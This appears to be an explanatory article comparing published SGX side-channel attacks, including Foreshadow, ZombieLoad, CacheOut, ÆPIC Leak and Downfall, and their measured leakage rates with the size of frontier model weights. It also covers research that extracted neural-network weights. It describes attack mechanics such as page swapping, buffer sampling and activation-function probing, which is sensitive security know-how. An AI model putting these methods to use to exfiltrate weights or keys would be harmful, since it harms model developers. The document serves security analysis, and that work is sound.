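# Side-channel leakage rates compared with the size of frontier model weights

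## What does an SGX enclave protect, and what does a side-channel leak take from it?

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, is a set of processor instructions with which a program can set aside a region of memory that no other software on the computer should be able to read. The region and the code in it are called an enclave. SGX is a type of trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that should keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner and operating system. Researchers have since read secrets out of enclaves many times through side channels, which are unintended effects of computation, such as timing or cache state, that let an observer infer secret data. They measured leak rates from a few bytes to a few thousand bytes per second.

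These speeds matter to AI developers because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. If a developer relies on a TEE to protect the weights on someone else's machine, an attacker could try to copy them byte by byte through a side-channel leak. The attacker could instead try to steal a 16- or 32-byte key that decrypts an encrypted copy of the weights. How useful a leak of a few thousand bytes per second would be for either attempt depends on what the enclave holds and exactly what leaks from it.

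### Whom an enclave shuts out

A program that uses SGX is split into an enclave and an ordinary, untrusted part. The processor blocks all access to the enclave from outside, except through entry points the developer declared in advance. Schwarz and Gruss explain in *How Trusted Execution Environments Fuel Research on Microarchitectural Attacks* that enclave code cannot request a file from the operating system directly and has to send the request through the untrusted part.

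Most computer security relies on the operating system to guard against malicious programs, but SGX is designed not to trust the operating system. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes SGX's purpose as protecting computation on a machine where all the privileged software may be malicious, including the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines). Intel had in mind customers who need to keep secrets from whoever administers the machine. A film studio wants its player to keep a decryption key from the viewer, who owns the computer, and a company that rents a cloud server may want to keep its data from the firm that runs the server. A model developer who places weights on a rented machine is in the same position. Because SGX is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the operating system, it is fair for researchers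 to give themselves that control in their tests.

An attacker who controls the operating system still has a great deal of power over the enclave. The operating system decides when the enclave runs and stops. It also maintains the page tables, which record where each 4-kilobyte page of memory lies, and it can change processor settings. In *SGAxe*, van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues needed a processor feature that operating systems had switched off on newer machines, so they used their administrator's rights to switch it back on, which the threat model allows. The enclave's author has no comparable means of defence, because enclave code runs with the rights of an ordinary user program.

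Intel also left side channels out of what SGX guarantees. Its stated position, which van Schaik and colleagues quote, was that "preventing side channel attacks is a matter for the enclave developer". Intel has still issued a series of processor updates against the worst leaks.

### Memory encryption, sealing and attestation

An enclave's data sits in the same memory chips as everything else on the machine, where someone with a probe on the wires could read it. The processor therefore encrypts the data before writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back. Gueron (2016) described the first version of the encryption engine in *Intel Software Guard Extensions (Intel SGX) Memory Encryption Engine (MEE)*. The engine encrypted data in 64-byte blocks with a 128-bit (16-byte) key. The hardware generated a new random key at every reset, and no software could access it. The engine also kept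 a counter and an authentication tag for each block. If someone altered a block in memory or replaced it with an old one, the check failed and the machine locked up until the next reset.

Server processors now use a different scheme to encrypt SGX memory. According to Intel (2026), the cipher is AES-XTS, a standard mode for encrypting storage and memory, with keys of 128 or 256 bits (16 or 32 bytes) and a separate key for SGX memory. The newer scheme is weaker against replay, in which someone with physical access puts old data back. Kisand and Randmets (2025), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, point out that replay is outside the scheme's scope, so it is not guaranteed to detect such an attack.

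Both versions encrypt data only outside the processor chip. In the processor's registers and caches, the data is plain text because the processor cannot compute on it otherwise. Software attacks on SGX take data from there, so a longer memory encryption key would not slow them down.

The memory key disappears at reset, and the enclave's contents are lost with it. An enclave must therefore save any data it needs to keep to disk. SGX protects that data by sealing it, which means encrypting it under a key that only the right enclave on the right processor can obtain. During manufacture Intel fuses a random root key into each processor and, according to van Schaik and colleagues, keeps no record of it. When an enclave requests its sealing key, the processor computes a 128-bit (16-byte) key from the root key, the chip's security version and the enclave's identity.

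The developer chooses which identity is used to compute the sealing key. If it is a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the enclave's initial code and data, only an exact copy of that software on that processor can recover the key, so an updated version of the program can't decrypt the old files. If it is a hash of the developer's public signing key, every enclave from that developer on the machine gets the same sealing key. In both cases the untrusted operating system stores the encrypted file, and the file's secrecy depends on a 16-byte key, whatever the file's size. Although the key can be computed only on that processor, someone who has copied it out can decrypt the file on any computer.

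Remote attestation, unlike sealing, lets someone elsewhere check that an enclave is real before sending it a secret. It provides a signed statement that particular software is running inside a genuine TEE. The processor first measures the enclave by hashing its initial contents. The Quoting Enclave, which Intel supplies, then signs this measurement together with details such as the hardware's security patch level. The remote party checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects, opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave, and then sends the secret. For a protected model, the secret could be the data-encryption key for the developer's stored weight file.

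The signature comes from an attestation key. In the current scheme this is a 32-byte private key for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, on a 256-bit curve. An older scheme called EPID used a different kind of key, and Intel shut down the service behind it on 2 April 2025. Between uses, the Quoting Enclave keeps its attestation key on disk, sealed with a 16-byte key. A thief who gets the attestation key can pass off a fake enclave as a real one.

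### Caches, and what an observer can see of them

Main memory is slow compared with the processor, so the processor keeps recently used data in caches on the chip. On the Intel processors that van Schaik and colleagues attacked, the fastest data cache holds 32 kibibytes (32,768 bytes) and the next fastest holds 256 kibibytes. Data moves between memory and the caches in 64-byte blocks called cache lines. The fastest cache has room for 512 lines, and a 16-byte key takes up a quarter of one line. Twelve line fill buffers, which hold 768 bytes in total, store lines on their way into the cache.

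A program that works through a large file brings it into the fastest cache a few kilobytes at a time, replacing what was there. An attack on the cache or the buffers can only catch what is in them at that moment. To copy a large file, the attacker must therefore wait for the program to load each part or find a way to fetch it.

An enclave shares most of this hardware with the other programs on the machine. A read from the fastest cache takes about a nanosecond, while a read from main memory can take close to a hundred. The attacker can fill part of a cache with their own data, let the enclave run, and then measure how long it takes to read that data back. Slow reads show which cache lines the enclave displaced, and from these the attacker can work out roughly which addresses it used. Memory encryption does not prevent this, and Gueron acknowledged at the outset that the encryption engine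 hides neither the time nor the address of a write to memory.

The observer learns which memory locations the enclave accessed, but nothing directly about the data in them. The precision depends on the method. According to the survey by Schwarz and Gruss, an attacker who watches the page tables can locate an access to within 4 kilobytes, and one who watches the largest cache, which all the processor's cores share, can locate it to within about 2 kilobytes. The most precise method in the survey distinguishes addresses 4 bytes apart.

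Memory access patterns can reveal a secret when the program's path depends on it. Some older encryption code runs one routine when a bit of the key is 1 and another when it is 0, so a record of which routines ran reveals the key. Careful developers avoid this by writing code that takes the same steps for every key. Most neural network arithmetic already works this way, because multiplying by a matrix of weights normally means reading all of them in the same order, whatever their values. The addresses can reveal the size of the matrix, but much less about the weights in it.

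### When the data itself leaks

Transient-execution attacks reveal the protected data itself. A modern processor starts instructions before earlier ones have finished, including some that turn out to be on the wrong path or that try to read memory they aren't allowed to access. When the processor detects the error, it discards the results, and the program continues as if those instructions had never run. However, the cache lines they loaded stay in the caches.

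An attacker exploits this in two steps. First, the discarded instructions read a secret byte and use its value to select one of 256 cache lines to load. The attacker then times reads from all 256 lines, and the fast one reveals the byte's value. Because the second step is an ordinary cache side channel, the literature often classes these attacks as side channels too, although they recover the secret directly, without needing to infer it from addresses. The procedure also partly explains the low speeds, since a normal copy moves billions of bytes per second, whereas here each byte requires a round of timing measurements, and many rounds fail.

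Code that takes the same steps for every key offers little protection, because the attacker no longer infers anything from those steps. Van Schaik and colleagues report that their technique works even while the enclave is idle.

Attacks of this kind differ in how much control the attacker has over what is read. Foreshadow, published in 2018, let attackers choose which enclave address to read. Several later attacks take whatever data is passing through the processor's internal buffers, from any program on the same core. *SGAxe* compares this to "drinking from the firehose". Much of what such an attack captures is not the data the attacker wanted, so its reported speed may not be the speed at which the attacker obtains that data.

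### What a leakage rate counts

A leakage rate is the number of bytes of secret data that an attack recovers per second under stated test conditions. The conditions matter as much as the number, because a test in which the enclave repeatedly loads the same secret will give a higher rate than a test against a program running normally.

The leakage rate also depends on which bytes the researchers count. The raw rate covers every byte the attack samples, while the usable rate covers only correct bytes of the data the attacker wants. A hypothetical attack might sample 1,000 bytes per second. If nine in ten are correct, and one in ten of those belongs to the wanted data, the usable rate is 90 bytes per second. A 16-byte key would take 0.016 seconds at the raw rate and about 0.18 seconds at the usable rate, a difference too small to matter to an attacker. A one-megabyte file would take about 17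 minutes at the raw rate and a little over three hours at the usable rate.

Even the second figure is generous to the attacker, since it assumes that no byte turns up twice. An attacker who cannot choose which byte comes next will sample many bytes repeatedly before getting the last few. Collecting every byte of that megabyte at random would take about 14 million usable samples on average, or roughly 44 hours at the same rate. Collecting the key this way would take about 0.6 seconds instead of 0.18.

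### How much an enclave can hold

For years, SGX enclaves had no room for a frontier model, so nobody could leak one from them. The first SGX processors were desktop and laptop chips. In the memory layout that Gueron presented for them, 96 megabytes held protected data and about another 26 held the tags and counters that guarded it. The operating system could move encrypted pages out to ordinary memory and back, so an enclave could exceed this limit, but it then ran much more slowly. A model of several hundred gigabytes would still have been thousands of times larger than the protected area.

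Intel removed this obstacle on servers by changing the encryption scheme. It no longer had to maintain the tree of counters, so it could offer far more protected memory. From 2021, the third-generation Xeon Scalable processors with the highest limits allowed 512 gigabytes each, or a terabyte in a server with two of them. SecurityWeek reported that Intel raised the standard allowance for most processors in the fourth generation. An enclave on such a server could hold the weights of a large model, though not those of the very largest.

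A developer might not put model weights in an SGX enclave, because SGX protects the main processor's memory, while frontier models run on graphics processors and similar accelerators with their own memory, which no SGX enclave covers. SGX is better suited to small, critical pieces of software, and *Конец эпохи SGX* (Antipov, 2026) lists storing cryptographic keys among its uses. An enclave in a system that serves a large model is therefore more likely to hold the encryption key for the weights than the weights themselves.

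Intel has already dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors. In October 2026 it announced that the coming Diamond Rapids Xeon server chips will be the last to include it (Tom's Hardware, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). Existing servers will get security updates until the early 2030s, while Intel moves its customers to Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine instead of part of one program.

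## How fast have published attacks read data out of SGX?

The measured rates come mainly from five attacks published between 2018 and 2023: Foreshadow, ZombieLoad, CacheOut, ÆPIC Leak and Downfall. Their fastest measured rate for data inside an enclave was 1.76 kilobytes per second, with about one byte in six wrong. The same papers include rates of up to nearly 40 kilobytes per second, but only in tests where an ordinary program, outside any enclave, kept loading data for the attacker to catch.

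Most of these attacks work best with hyperthreading, which lets one physical core run two programs at once. The programs share the core's caches and buffers, so an attacker can sample data that an enclave on the same core is using.

### Foreshadow: any address, but no published speed

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that reads L1, the fastest data cache. Unlike earlier attacks on SGX, it does not rely on a weakness in the enclave's own code.

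A program outside an enclave that tries to read enclave memory normally receives a dummy value. *Foreshadow-NG* (Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) explains how the attack avoids this. The processor looks for the requested data in the L1 cache while checking whether the program may read it, apparently to save time. If the page tables mark the page as absent, the processor stops before the SGX check. By then it may already have passed the cached data to instructions that it will later discard, and those instructions can reveal the data through cache timing.

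The attacker can choose which address to read, as long as its contents are in L1. An attacker who controls the operating system can put them there. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) found in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* that when the operating system moves an encrypted enclave page back into protected memory, the processor leaves the whole 4-kilobyte page in L1 as plain text. By repeating this for each page, the attacker can read the entire enclave one byte at a time, even if the enclave never runs.

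The 2019 article on Foreshadow gives no rate in bytes per second. It reports the keys that the attack stole, including the attestation key of Intel's Quoting Enclave. It therefore shows that an attacker could read every byte of an enclave, but not how long that would take.

The flaw affected all SGX-capable Core processors of the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, according to the researchers' website, *Foreshadow*. Intel responded with new microcode, the updatable low-level program inside a processor. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *Intel SGX at Risk From Foreshadow Speculative Execution Attack*, Intel said that it had released the microcode earlier in 2018 and that matching updates for operating systems and hypervisors were available from August. Weisse and colleagues review defences that include emptying L1 when switching between programs that don't trust each other, and keeping such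 programs off the same core.

### ZombieLoad: whatever passes through the core

*ZombieLoad* (Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues, 2019) reported that the line fill buffers, through which data enters L1, also leak. When the processor has to resolve a complication with a load instruction internally, it may briefly give the instruction leftover data from an earlier load or store. That data can belong to the other program on the core, including an enclave.

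The attacker can choose which of the 64 bytes in a buffer entry to read, but not which address the entry came from, so the attack samples whatever the core happens to be loading or storing.

To measure speed, the researchers had one half of a Core i7-8650U laptop processor read the same value repeatedly while they ran the attack on the other half for ten seconds. The slowest of several versions recovered 0.08 kilobytes per second, with 52.7 percent of the values correct. Two others reached 5.30 and 7.73 kilobytes per second, with 86 and 76 percent correct. The fastest reached 39.66 kilobytes per second, with 99.99 percent correct. It relied on TSX, a feature that lets a program run a group of instructions that take effect together or not at all. Such a group can fail in a way that triggers the leak.

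The highest rate for any of the five attacks is 39.66 kilobytes per second, but it is a poor measure of how fast an attacker could collect new data. The victim loaded only one value, so correct samples after the first gave the attacker no new information. The test also did not involve an enclave.

A second test by Schwarz and colleagues comes closer to moving real data. A program in one virtual machine deliberately sent a message to an attacker in another, wrapping each byte in a four-byte packet with a checksum and a sequence number so that the attacker could discard everything else. An enclave does not label its secrets this way. The message arrived without errors at up to 26.8 kilobits (3.35 kilobytes) per second, compared with 5.30 kilobytes per second for the same method in the simpler test on the same type of processor. On a rented cloud server without TSX, the rate fell to about 250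 bytes per second.

The paper gives no leakage rate for enclaves. In a test on a Core i7-7700, the researchers held an enclave at one instruction so that the processor kept reloading the same 16-byte key. In 30 of 100 runs, the candidates they recovered included the full key.

Intel's first fix, in May 2019, was microcode that lets the operating system overwrite the leaky buffers whenever the processor switches between programs. Schwarz and colleagues told Intel within days that it was incomplete. *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the remaining leak ran at only about 0.1 bytes per second. Intel dealt with the TSX version in November 2019. For SGX, its microcode stopped TSX from running on one half of a core while an enclave ran on the other.

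### CacheOut: a picture from an enclave

*CacheOut*, which the later *SGAxe* attack builds on, turned that residue into a practical leak. Van Schaik and colleagues found that data the processor evicts from L1 sometimes passes through the line fill buffers. An attacker can therefore wait until Intel's fix has overwritten them, then push the victim's data out of L1 and back into the buffers.

This also let the attacker choose which data to read, which ZombieLoad did not. The attacker selects which cache line to push out by filling a particular part of L1, and uses a further technique to select the byte within the line. Against an enclave, the attacker can also choose the page, using the same page swapping as Foreshadow. The researchers ran their enclave tests on a Core i7-8665U, a Whiskey Lake laptop processor with hardware fixes for Foreshadow and ZombieLoad.

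The paper's headline speed is 2.85 KiB/s, or about 2,900 bytes per second. The researchers measured it by counting how often they recovered the correct value from a small victim program written for the test, which kept using one byte value at a location the attacker knew. Victim and attacker ran side by side on one core through hyperthreading. When they took turns on the core instead, the best rate was 81 bytes per second, and reaching it required first clearing unwanted data with Intel's buffer-clearing instruction.

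The enclave test was much slower. The researchers tried to copy a 128-by-194-pixel picture of the Mona Lisa out of an enclave. They sampled each byte position 2,500 times, which took 7.75 seconds for a 64-byte cache line and 496 seconds for a 4-kilobyte page. In an average run they saw 36 percent of the image data, at a reported rate of 24.54 bytes per second, less than a hundredth of the synthetic peak. After five runs they had seen 71 percent.

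Even 24.54 bytes per second appears to overstate how fast new data arrived. Thirty-six percent of a 4,096-byte page is about 1,475 bytes, which over 496 seconds is about 3 bytes per second. The reported rate probably counts every correct sample, including repeated samples of the same byte. Over all five runs, the attackers gained about 1.2 new bytes per second.

The later runs also recovered less new data than chance would suggest. If every byte had the same 36 percent chance of being recovered in each run, five runs should have recovered 89 percent of the picture. They recovered 71 percent, so some bytes must have been harder to recover than others, and a sixth or seventh run would have added less than the equal-chance calculation predicts. At three bytes per pixel, the picture fills only about 18 pages, which would take two and a half hours per run and more than twelve hours for all five.

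Seeing a byte was not the same as knowing it, either. The samples left several candidates for a pixel, and the researchers picked the one whose colour best matched the neighbouring pixels. This took only a few seconds and produced a recognisable Mona Lisa, but it works because neighbouring pixels in a picture tend to look alike. (The team also tried a small neural network, which ran outside SGX.)

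Intel planned to release microcode against CacheOut on 9 June 2020. Van Schaik and colleagues tested preview versions and found that they stopped the attack.

### ÆPIC Leak: faster, with permanent gaps

The other four attacks infer data from cache timing. *ÆPIC Leak* describes a flaw, found by Borrello, Kogler and colleagues in 2021, that lets an attacker read data directly from some Intel processors. The leak is in the interface to the interrupt controller, the part of a core that handles signals from other cores and devices. Each of the controller's registers takes up 16 bytes of address space, of which only the first 4 have a defined value. On affected processors, reading the other 12 returned old data from the superqueue, a buffer between the second-level cache and the large cache that all cores share.

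Only the operating system can read these registers, so the flaw matters mainly for SGX, where the operating system is assumed to be the attacker. It affected the Ice Lake and Alder Lake generations. Ice Lake includes the third-generation Xeon server processors, which support large enclaves.

This attack also lets the attacker choose what to read. Borrello and colleagues repeatedly swapped the chosen enclave page in and out of protected memory, which sent its contents through the superqueue each time. They selected a cache line within the page by generating memory traffic on the core's other hardware thread, which made leftover data from the matching position stay in the buffer longer.

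The attack can read at most 37.5 percent of a page, or 1,536 of its 4,096 bytes, however often the attacker repeats it. It reaches only every second cache line, and within those lines it misses the first 4 bytes of every 16 because the controller's own data overwrites them. An attacker can recover some of the rest when the enclave loads it into registers. The processor saves an enclave's registers to memory when it interrupts the enclave, and part of that saved copy is readable. Because a standard copying routine passes data through one of those registers, the researchers could leak half of any data that an enclave copied this way. Unlike reading a stored page, this route requires the enclave to run and handle the data.

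To measure the speed, the researchers had an enclave on a Core i5-1035G1 laptop processor fill a page with random numbers, then checked the leaked bytes against the real ones. With 2,000 repetitions for each cache line, they read 334.8 bytes per second, and 7.8 percent were wrong. Reducing the repetitions to 200 raised the speed to 1.76 kilobytes per second and the error rate to 16 percent.

This test is the best available guide to how fast an attack can read stored data from an enclave. The data was random, so the attackers could not guess bytes from their neighbours as they could with the picture. At the slower setting, ÆPIC Leak takes about 4.6 seconds to read the readable part of a page, while CacheOut needed 496 seconds to read a similar share. However, CacheOut could fill some of its gaps with further runs, whereas ÆPIC Leak's gaps in a stored page are permanent.

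Intel was still working on a fix when the researchers published. The researchers proposed several fixes and found that switching the interrupt controller to its newer x2APIC mode closed the leak completely, because that mode removes the faulty interface. An operating system can choose the mode, but an SGX attacker controls the operating system, so the researchers wanted microcode to enforce x2APIC or remote attestation to check that it was on.

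### Downfall: a fast channel and a slow enclave test

The most recent of the five attacks, Moghimi's *Downfall*, uses the gather instruction, which collects values from scattered places in memory into one wide register. Moghimi found that gather can briefly pass on old data from buffers that both halves of a core share. He calls these SIMD register buffers, after the vector instructions ("single instruction, multiple data") that process several values at once. Instructions that encrypt data, copy memory quickly or restore saved registers also leave data there. Moghimi ran more than 15,000 test cases covering 1,604 instructions, and 47 percent of the cases leaked.

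A Downfall attacker can choose which part of a wide register to read, but not which buffer entry the data comes from. In this respect, Downfall resembles ZombieLoad more than CacheOut.

The best-known speed Moghimi reported, 5,870 bytes per second, was for a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to pass data even though they should have no connection. The sender kept loading data in whatever way leaked best, and the receiver knew what to expect. Moghimi ran each version of the test for 60 seconds on four processors. The top figure came from a Core i7-1165G7, a Tiger Lake laptop chip that has no SGX. The best results on the other three were 2,570 bytes per second on a Cascade Lake server chip, 70 on a Kaby Lake laptop chip, and 58 on an Ice Lake server chip, the only one of the four from a server line with large enclaves.

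These differences don't prove that the processors that leaked more slowly are safer by the same margin. Moghimi developed and tuned the attack on the Tiger Lake machine and did not investigate why it worked so poorly on Ice Lake. Someone who tuned it for a server might extract data faster.

The paper's one higher figure, 8,734 bytes per second, is for a related attack that feeds false values into a victim's gather instructions. The victim was an ordinary program containing suitable code, and the researcher had arranged its memory to make the attack efficient.

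In the SGX experiment, Moghimi first put a known pattern into an enclave's registers on the Kaby Lake chip and showed that he could read it without relying on hyperthreading. He then used the same method on a 16-byte sealing key. He paused the enclave just after it had loaded the key, then interrupted it repeatedly so that the processor kept saving and restoring the same registers. Each pass lasted 10 seconds and recovered 4 bytes, so the key took four passes. Sometimes he had to start again because an unrelated value had appeared more often than the right one.

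The paper does not convert this into a rate, but sixteen bytes in 40 seconds would be at best 0.4 bytes per second, about 15,000 times slower than the covert channel's 5,870 bytes per second. Moghimi had no reason to make the attack faster, since 40 seconds is short enough for stealing a key, so 0.4 is not the attack's limit. Even so, the covert channel's rate is not a sound estimate for reading data out of an enclave.

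Intel prepared a microcode update for August 2023, when Moghimi's findings became public. The update stops the gather instruction from passing data to later instructions before the processor has confirmed the data is correct. Intel told Moghimi that newer designs, including its Sapphire Rapids servers, did not have the flaw.

### What keeps the rates low

Several separate costs make these attacks so much slower than ordinary copying.

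Most attempts fail, so an attacker has to sample the same position many times before the right value stands out. In one of CacheOut's tests without hyperthreading, the best setting recovered the victim's data in 4.8 percent of attempts. In another test, between two virtual machines, the bytes of an encryption key showed up in 20 of 10,000 attempts. The enclave picture took 2,500 samples per byte position. A single attempt lasts about 50 microseconds, so each position took about an eighth of a second, and 64 positions take 7.75 seconds at that rate.

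Cache timing takes up much of each attempt. To recover one byte, the attack times 256 reads. All but one should go to main memory, so the scan takes about 25 microseconds. By this rough estimate, an attack that recovers one byte per scan could not exceed 40,000 bytes per second, even if every attempt succeeded. ZombieLoad's best result, on the easiest possible target, was 39.66 kilobytes per second.

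Attackers can get more data from each scan by sending several bytes at once, but each byte needs its own 256 cache lines, so there are more lines to time. Moghimi caught up to 22 bytes in a single attempt this way. He also ran the leaking step 32 times before each scan, which raised the yield only from 809 to 903 four-byte values per second.

Unrelated data is often a bigger obstacle than timing. When van Schaik and colleagues attacked an encryption program outside SGX, they sampled 8.90 KiB/s in total, but only 63 bytes per second, or about 1 byte in 140, were useful. The rest came from whatever else the core was doing, including running the attack itself.

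ÆPIC Leak, which doesn't use cache timing, shows how much identifying the enclave's data can slow an attack. Each leaking read returns 4 bytes and takes about 437 processor cycles. Even on a slow processor running at a billion cycles per second, that would be roughly 9 million bytes of leftover data per second. The attack's top rate on an enclave was about 5,000 times lower. Every byte it reads is real data from somewhere in the machine, and nearly all the effort goes into working out which bytes belong to the enclave. To do this, Borrello and colleagues first recorded what leaked when they targeted a different page, then compared it with what leaked when they targeted the page they wanted. They ignored values that were equally common in both recordings and took the most frequent of the rest.

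Page swapping also takes time. It lets the attacker fetch any page without waiting for the enclave to use it, but the processor has to encrypt the page on the way out, then decrypt and verify it on the way back. Each swap moves a full 4,096 bytes, even if the attacker wants a single 64-byte line. L1 has room for only eight such pages. CacheOut filled all of it with copies of one page to improve the chances of pushing out the right data, so it could work on only one page at a time.

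The published rates are not a firm upper limit. Small teams reached them while proving that a leak existed, mostly with short secrets in mind, and a determined attacker could probably improve on them. The versions of ZombieLoad differ in speed by a factor of about 500 on the same processor, depending on how they trigger the leak, and Van Schaik and colleagues left getting a cleaner signal to future work. An attacker would still have to sample repeatedly and sort out unrelated data.

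### Trading accuracy for speed

Taking fewer samples of each byte makes an attack faster but less accurate. ÆPIC Leak provides the clearest measurement of this tradeoff because the researchers changed only the number of repetitions. Cutting it from 2,000 to 200 made the attack about five times faster and doubled the share of wrong bytes. The speedup was less than tenfold, so each cache line seems to have taken some time that did not depend on the number of repetitions.

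About 78 of every 1,000 bytes are wrong with the careful setting and about 160 with the fast one, and the attacker does not know which. If the data is a key, the attacker can test many candidates on another computer, because a wrong key fails to decrypt anything. A picture is still usable with a few wrong pixels. For other data, the attacker must either accept the errors or take more readings, which uses up the time the faster setting saved.

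Within a single method, reading data faster lowers accuracy, but one method can be both faster and more accurate than another. ZombieLoad's fastest version was also its most accurate because it used TSX, which leaked data with less noise. After Intel blocked the TSX version, only slower and less reliable versions remained.

The table sets the measurements side by side. A kilobyte (kB) is 1,000 bytes and a kibibyte (KiB) is 1,024.

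| Attack and test | Rate | What the rate counts | Coverage | Error | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | None in the 2019 article | – | Any page of an enclave | Not given | Microcode and system updates in 2018 |
| ZombieLoad, Core i7-8650U | 0.08 to 39.66 kB/s | Samples of one fixed value, outside SGX | Whatever the core loads or stores | 0.01% to 47.3% | Microcode in May and November 2019; the first fix left about 0.1 B/s |
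| CacheOut, synthetic victim | 2.85 KiB/s at peak | Correct readings of one byte value at a known location, outside SGX | One location | Counts correct readings only | Microcode due June 2020; preview versions worked |
| CacheOut, picture in an enclave, Core i7-8665U | 24.54 B/s | Correct samples, apparently with repeats; about 3 new bytes per second | 36% per run, 71% after five runs | Not given; several candidates per pixel | As above |
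| ÆPIC Leak, 2,000 repetitions, Core i5-1035G1 | 334.8 B/s | Random data stored in an enclave | 37.5% of each page | 7.8% | Intel working on a fix at publication; x2APIC mode closes the leak |
| ÆPIC Leak, 200 repetitions, Core i5-1035G1 | 1.76 kB/s | Random data stored in an enclave | 37.5% of each page | 16% | As above |
| Downfall, covert channel, Core i7-1165G7 | 5,870 B/s | Data from a cooperating program, outside SGX | Whatever the sender loads | Not given | Microcode announced for August 2023 |
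| Downfall, key in an enclave | About 0.4 B/s at best | 16 bytes in four 10-second passes | One key held in a register | Some attempts failed and needed a rerun | As above |

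## What happened when researchers tried to leak neural-network weights?

Researchers tried most of the attacks above on keys, pictures or test values. Van Schaik and colleagues also used CacheOut, which pushes chosen data out of the fastest cache and reads it from a leaky buffer, to steal a neural network. They recovered nearly all of its 376 weights in 40 seconds. Researchers have since attacked networks with millions or billions of weights, but they got an approximate copy, a small share of the weights or some other secret.

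### A classifier with 376 weights

The victim was a program, built with the Fast Artificial Neural Network library, that identified which of three languages a text was in. Its weights took 4 bytes each and 1,504 bytes in total, less than a twentieth of the processor's fastest cache. The program ran normally, not in an enclave. It classified text repeatedly while the attacker's program, running on the same core's other hardware thread, sampled each byte position 5,000 times.

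The attack took 40 seconds on average and collected 17.08 KiB of raw data per second, of which 662 bytes were usable. The usable data must include the same bytes many times, because 40 seconds at 662 bytes per second is about 26,000 bytes, nearly 18 times the size of the model. New data arrived at about 38 bytes per second.

The samples contained 98.4 percent of the weights, mixed with a lot of noise. When the researchers took the most frequent value at each position, they got 63 percent of the weights right. Training tends to keep weights small, and in the 4-byte number format the leading byte of a small weight has only a few likely values. The researchers threw out candidates with any other leading byte, which raised the accuracy to 93 percent. They gained a few more percentage points by penalizing candidates that contained the two byte values most common in CacheOut's noise.

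In the timed runs, the first guess was right for 95.2 percent of the weights, or about 358 of the 376. Allowing five guesses per weight raised the success rate only to 96.6 percent, which still missed about 13 weights. Van Schaik and colleagues did not report how well a classifier rebuilt from the stolen weights would work.

They repeated the theft between two virtual machines on the same core. It took 377 seconds, and the first guess was right for 93.95 percent of the weights. New data arrived at about 4 bytes per second.

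The attackers also had to know where each weight belonged, because a weight sets the strength of the connection between two particular neurons. The library stores the weights one after another, and van Schaik and colleagues found that the list always started at the same offset within a memory page. An attacker can learn that offset in advance on another computer, then use CacheOut to target the right cache lines.

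An attack like ZombieLoad captures whatever data the core is loading but doesn't show where the data came from. This may not matter much for a short key, because sixteen bytes in unknown order have at most about 21 trillion arrangements, and a computer can try them all. A computer couldn't try every arrangement of 376 weights, because the number of arrangements has 807 digits.

### Partial bits and substitute models

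The next attempt, *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021), targeted much larger networks and did not try to copy them exactly. It used Rowhammer, an effect in which rapidly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in adjacent rows. Whether a bit flips depends on the bits around it, so attackers can infer a victim's bits in neighbouring rows by watching for flips in their own data. The attacker was an ordinary program on a desktop computer with older DDR3 memory, and no TEE protected the model. Against an SGX enclave, the same method should yield only encrypted bits.

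The attackers' main target was ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million one-byte weights. After about 17 days they had recovered the top bit of roughly 90 percent of the weights, and all eight bits of 55 to 63 percent, depending on the layer. They recovered complete weights at 4 to 5 bytes per second.

The researchers filled the gaps in the stolen weights by training a substitute network on 4,096 images, about 8 percent of the original training set. During training, they held the fully known weights constant and kept the partly known ones within the range their known bits allowed. The substitute classified 89.15 percent of test images correctly, compared with 93.16 percent for the original and 72.68 percent for a network trained on the same images without any stolen bits.

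Most of that gain came from the top bits. When the attackers targeted those bits first and used no others, the theft took 10.4 days and the substitute reached 88.65 percent. An attacker who wants a working model may need only about an eighth of its data, but does need most of that eighth. A substitute built from every bit recovered in a shorter, 7.5-day attack scored 75.9 percent, hardly better than one trained without stolen bits.

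Rakin and colleagues also report a substitute for VGG-11, which has 132 million weights. The substitute scored 84.67 percent, against the original's 89.96. They list the same 17 days for it, but they seem to have measured the leak on ResNet-18 and assumed that the same share of bits would leak from VGG-11. VGG-11 is twelve times as large, so it would probably take longer.

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacked networks running inside a TEE, AMD's SEV. Like *Cipher Steal*, a related attack on a network's inputs, it exploited a weakness in such systems, which is that their memory encryption is deterministic. The same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so the machine's owner can see when a value returns, even without being able to decrypt it. The pattern of repeats carries information about the computation.

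Yuan and colleagues used such patterns to generate new weights with a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. The attacker does not need to know the victim network's structure or have any valid inputs for it. They generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which reached between 77 and 97 percent accuracy in tests. These are also working substitutes, but the method never recovers the victim's own weights, so its speed can't be compared with a leakage rate in bytes per second.

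### Weights from an SGX enclave

Someone watching memory addresses can't learn the weights from matrix multiplication, but can learn them from the next step, the activation function. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then passes the total to this function. Many software libraries run different code for the function depending on whether the total is very large, very small or in between.

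In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) extracted weights from a real SGX enclave. They controlled the operating system, so they could pause the enclave after every instruction and record which memory pages it touched. Those records showed which path the code took through the activation function. They varied an input until the path changed. At that point, the neuron's total equals a threshold listed in the library's public source code, so the attacker can calculate the weight.

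The network had only 11 inputs. With about 20 runs per weight, Spielman and colleagues recovered every weight and bias in the first layer with an average error below 1 percent. With 55 runs, they recovered them to more than five decimal places. They recovered deeper layers only in part and under particular conditions. An attacker can choose the first layer's inputs, but later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones.

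### Measuring the chip from outside

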